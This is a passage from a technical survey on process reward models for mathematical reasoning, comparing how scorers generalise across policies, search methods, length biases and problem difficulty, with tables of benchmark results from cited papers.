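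A scorer can remain useful when the policy changes. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), PRMs trained on solutions by a Mistral model still helped to choose among solutions by stronger policies. However, the strongest policy's solutions sometimes received high scores because of the scorer's errors, and the ORMs in the same test became unreliable.

### The best search method depends on the policy and the scorer

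*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of such mismatches. It paired seven published PRMs with Llama and Qwen policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME. It compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which splits a beam search into several independent ones to keep the traces varied.

Whether search worked could depend on the PRM. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, search guided by the Skywork PRMs or by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRMs kept improving as the budget grew. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, search could do worse than majority voting. Best-of-N, which applies an unreliable score only once per trace rather than at every step as search does, was usually the better way to use those PRMs.

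The best method also varied with the policy's size and the problem's difficulty. In the table, easy problems are those the policy solves more than 50% of the time, and hard problems are those it solves less than 10% of the time.

| Policy (parameters) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
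| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that strong policies do not need a scorer to pick each step. The smaller gains for stronger policies fit this explanation. The best combination of method and scorer raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy from 39.0% with majority voting to 66.2%, but raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen policy only from 87.2% to 91.8%. Value-Guided Search's lead over majority voting also narrowed, to 61.0% against 59.6% for a 14-billion-parameter policy.

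These figures come from the method that did best against the correct answers, so a real system would first have to find out which method to use. The reported savings also depend on how the paper counts the scorer's compute. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the paper reports a 36-fold efficiency gain over majority voting, and its best result used a 72-billion-parameter PRM. A trace scored by that PRM takes about 11 times as much compute as an unscored one. If the 36-fold figure counts only the policy's compute, the saving is about threefold once the PRM is included.

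The comparison in the title holds narrowly on MATH but not on AIME. With 512 samples per problem, the 1-billion-parameter policy scored 72.2% on MATH, compared with 71.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model with one trace. On AIME, the smaller model scored 10.0% and the larger one 23.3%.

The PRM with the best benchmark score may not be the best one to use. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that PRMs that were better at detecting errors generally guided search better. Liu, Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in an experiment with six PRMs and two policies, but with large exceptions. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM was only average at finding errors on ProcessBench, yet it came first in four of the six combinations of policy and search method. The ranking of the PRMs also changed with the policy.

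### Length and other biases

The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model but were trained on solutions from different policies. These solutions averaged 237 tokens for one PRM and 333 for the other. When each PRM guided the same policy with the same number of samples, the policy generated nearly twice as many tokens under the PRM trained on longer solutions. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward solutions of the length each PRM was trained on. Two searches with the same number of samples can therefore differ nearly twofold in compute.

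In one example, the problem is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the PRM trained on shorter solutions used 890 tokens and gave 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. Search with the other PRM used 2,419 tokens and found the correct answer, 2220. The final step scored 0.81 in both cases.

Length can also affect the score of a single step. In two correct solutions to a problem about bags of coins, a final step of 31 tokens scored 0.68 and a final step of 283 tokens scored 0.12. In other examples, PRMs gave low scores to correct algebra, placed an error at the wrong step, or missed it entirely. One solution used the wrong side of a right-angled triangle as the hypotenuse, and every step scored at least 0.90. These faults appeared on MATH problems like those in the training data as well as on AIME, so a change of model or difficulty cannot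 explain all of them.

### Where the figures for response shift come from

In a response shift test, the questions stay the same but the answers differ from those in the training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that a scorer's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when they translated the English answers into French, Spanish and German, and to 70.29% when they translated only the prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite the drop to 65.69% but attribute it to random word changes. LeVine and colleagues tested random word changes in a separate experiment and explicitly do not present them as typical of any real shift.

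Their scorer predicted which of two summaries people would prefer, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time. It did not check reasoning or rate unfinished text. The experiment supports the general claim that scorers are more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar questions, but it gives little evidence of how much worse a PRM performs when the policy changes.

The survey's other figure, a drop of up to 7% when a different model writes the answers, comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which also studies preferences. The drop applies to scores derived from a policy's own probabilities after training on people's preferences. These scores generalised worse than those of a separate reward model. The experiments with PRMs by Yang and colleagues and by Liu, Gao and colleagues are better evidence about reasoning.

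### Traces that correct themselves

Longer reasoning poses a different problem, even on the same questions, because a PRM trained to reject everything after the first error will penalise a trace that recovers. In Yang and colleagues' test of published scorers, described earlier, the Skywork PRM accepted 93% of correct traces that contained no errors, but 59% of those that contained an error and repaired it.

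Yang and colleagues found that two PRMs failed in opposite ways when judging individual steps in long traces. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM accepted only 38% of the correct steps. The PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues accepted 97% of them, but 37% of all the steps it accepted were wrong.

Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the harm to search. They used Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM with six policies on 500 MATH problems, with a budget of 64 for both best-of-N and beam search. The adaptive version used their recalibrated scorer, described earlier, to decide how many continuations to generate at each step.

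| Policy | Best-of-64 (%) | Beam search (%) | Adaptive beam search (%) | Generations used by adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 47.6 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 99% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 64.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 76.6 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 60% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 85.4 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama), 8 billion | 82.4 | 70.2 | 85.4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen), 7 billion | 86.4 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 37% |

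Beam search beat best-of-64 for all four policies that write short solutions but lost to it for both that write long ones, by 12 points in one case. This is probably because the PRM's scores were unreliable for unfinished, untidy reasoning but could still be used to identify a good finished trace. The adaptive version recovered the loss with far fewer generations, perhaps because a smaller pool makes it less likely that the search selects a prefix the PRM has scored too highly.

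Long reasoning has few clear boundaries between steps, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on about 2,000 traces that a language model had divided into steps by meaning. Their PRM did not depend entirely on these divisions. They tested it on AIME traces from a small DeepSeek-R1 model, ten per problem, of which at most two were correct. It picked a correct trace for 50% of the problems when they split the text at blank lines and 53% when they split it at words such as "wait", compared with 33% and 37%, respectively, for the best published PRM.

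It is less clear how much of that success came from labelling the steps after the first error. When Yang and colleagues discarded those labels but kept the same solutions, accuracy on MATH with 64 traces fell only from 79.2% to 78.0%. Adding solutions to restore the original number of labels closed the gap on MATH, and the remaining difference on AIME was two problems out of 30. Training on long traces of any kind may therefore matter more than the exact labelling rule.

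Rollout labels also mark some faulty steps as correct because the model repairs the error later in the rollout. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model read each successful rollout and check whether it explicitly corrects the step under evaluation. If it does, the rollout no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. This makes sense for a model that scores correctness, but it would remove accurate information from a value model's labels, because value includes the chance of a repair.

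Models may also recover from mistakes less often than you would expect from their long traces. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows it. Training on traces with more reflection made models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers rather than their ability to correct wrong ones. The analysis does not cover repairs made before the first answer, like the one in the pen problem.

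Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that an error in the first step substantially worsened the rest of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, even though these models can backtrack. Using a reward model to keep only good first steps reduced the compute used for inference by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy. A scorer can therefore be useful at the start of a long trace even if it judges later corrections badly.

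### ReasonFlux-PRM

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a long, disorderly thinking section followed by a short, tidy response. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, built a scorer for both parts. It learned from about 10,000 traces, and the target score for each thinking step combines three measures:

- Alignment is the similarity in meaning between the thinking step and the corresponding step of the final response.
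- Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is sound.
- Coherence is how well the step follows from the previous one, compared with unrelated steps.

The highest of the three scores gets the most weight. If the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.53. A sound step can therefore score well even if it doesn't appear in the final response.

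Another score rates the whole strategy. GPT-4o extracts an outline of the method, and a different model tries several times to solve the problem by following the outline. The score is that model's success rate, which resembles a value for the outline rather than for a prefix.

Zou and colleagues first tested whether scorers could choose good training data. They used each scorer to pick 1,000 of 59,000 traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the selection.

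| Traces chosen by | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 13.3 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM, 72 billion | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same PRM, reading only final responses | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| People | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7 billion | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The *Math-Shepherd* PRM did no better than chance, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM did slightly better without the thinking than with it. ReasonFlux-PRM's selection led to about 30 more solved problems on MATH and 12 more on GPQA-Diamond than human selection did.

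ReasonFlux-PRM, used as part of the reward in GRPO, raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on four tests from 56.3% to 61.3%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM of the same size raised it to 58.5%. The step scores went into a single reward for each trace, so this result does not show a benefit from giving steps different amounts of credit.

ReasonFlux-PRM can make training more efficient, but it cannot replace a value model in search or early stopping. Its step scores depend on the final response, which does not exist while the policy is still generating its reasoning.

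### Problems harder than the training set

Most PRMs were trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, and they are worse at finding errors in solutions to harder problems. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench. The scores for Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), and the rest come from *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

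| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM, 7 billion | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o, a general model not trained specifically on these step labels, also loses 26 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, so much of the decline may come from hard solutions being hard to check. Only the Skywork PRM, which loses 50 points, declines much more than GPT-4o. Cinquin and colleagues found a related effect in search, where their PRM's scores correlated less strongly with correct answers on problem sets outside its training data.

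Scores also become too optimistic. Across Park and colleagues' six policies, the PRM's calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME, almost all of it from overestimates.

A scorer trained on easier problems can still help on harder ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues report an experiment by Sun and colleagues (not the group behind speculative rejection) in which weighting votes with such PRMs improved on majority voting by 8–10%. PPO with these PRMs as rewards produced a policy with 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for fine-tuning on worked solutions to all the problems, including the hard ones.

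### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to retrain the scorer on the new policy's rollouts. Park and colleagues did this by changing only the scorer's output layer. Their recalibration lowered calibration error on AIME to 0.10 or less for all six policies, even though it used no AIME problems. Standard corrections that rescale every score by the same rule did not work well there, because they cannot lower scores on hard problems without also lowering them on easy ones.

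Labelling even 500 questions takes 320,000 rollouts if a developer samples eight traces per question, with ten steps each and eight rollouts per step. Labelling a full training set takes much more compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label close to a million steps with eight rollouts each. A value model for another policy would need new labels.

Judging whether a step is correct avoids this dependence on the policy but requires a capable judge. In Yang and colleagues' manual check, OpenAI's o1 labelled 96% of steps correctly and GPT-4o only 67%.

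A scorer can also be trained on solutions by several models. This exposes it to more writing styles, but it does not make one value correct for every policy. Value-Guided Search used prefixes by four policies, but its labels reflected only the smallest one. None of these experiments varied only the mix of policies, so the benefit of mixing has not been measured. Liu, Xu and colleagues add that broader data mostly help with the kinds of shift that developers thought to include.

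Zhu and colleagues instead give the scorer worked examples when it runs. Their program finds similar questions in a database, then searches their solutions for steps like the one under evaluation. The scorer reads both before it judges the step. Using both raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 59.9 to 65.8, and using only the similar questions gave 65.0. The gain was 6.4 points on Omni-MATH and 9.0 on GSM8K, so retrieval helped generally, not only on harder problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM reached 73.5 without retrieval, which suggests that better training labels help more.

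Retrieval also makes scoring slower. The scorer has to process the extra examples, and the similar steps it retrieves differ for each step of the trace. Each step therefore needs a separate input, whereas an ordinary PRM can score a whole trace in one pass. Zhu and colleagues tested only error detection, so it is unknown whether the extra accuracy would justify the extra compute in search.

*V0* (2026) addresses the dependence on the policy itself. The value model receives a list of questions that the policy has already attempted, with the results, and predicts the policy's chance of success on a new question. According to *V0.5* (2026), one network turns the questions into numerical summaries, and another infers the success rate from the list in a single pass. When the policy changes, the program replaces the list without changing the value model. In the geometry example, the same model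 could give different values for the weak and strong policies because their lists differ. However, *V0* leaves the scoring of partial traces to future work.
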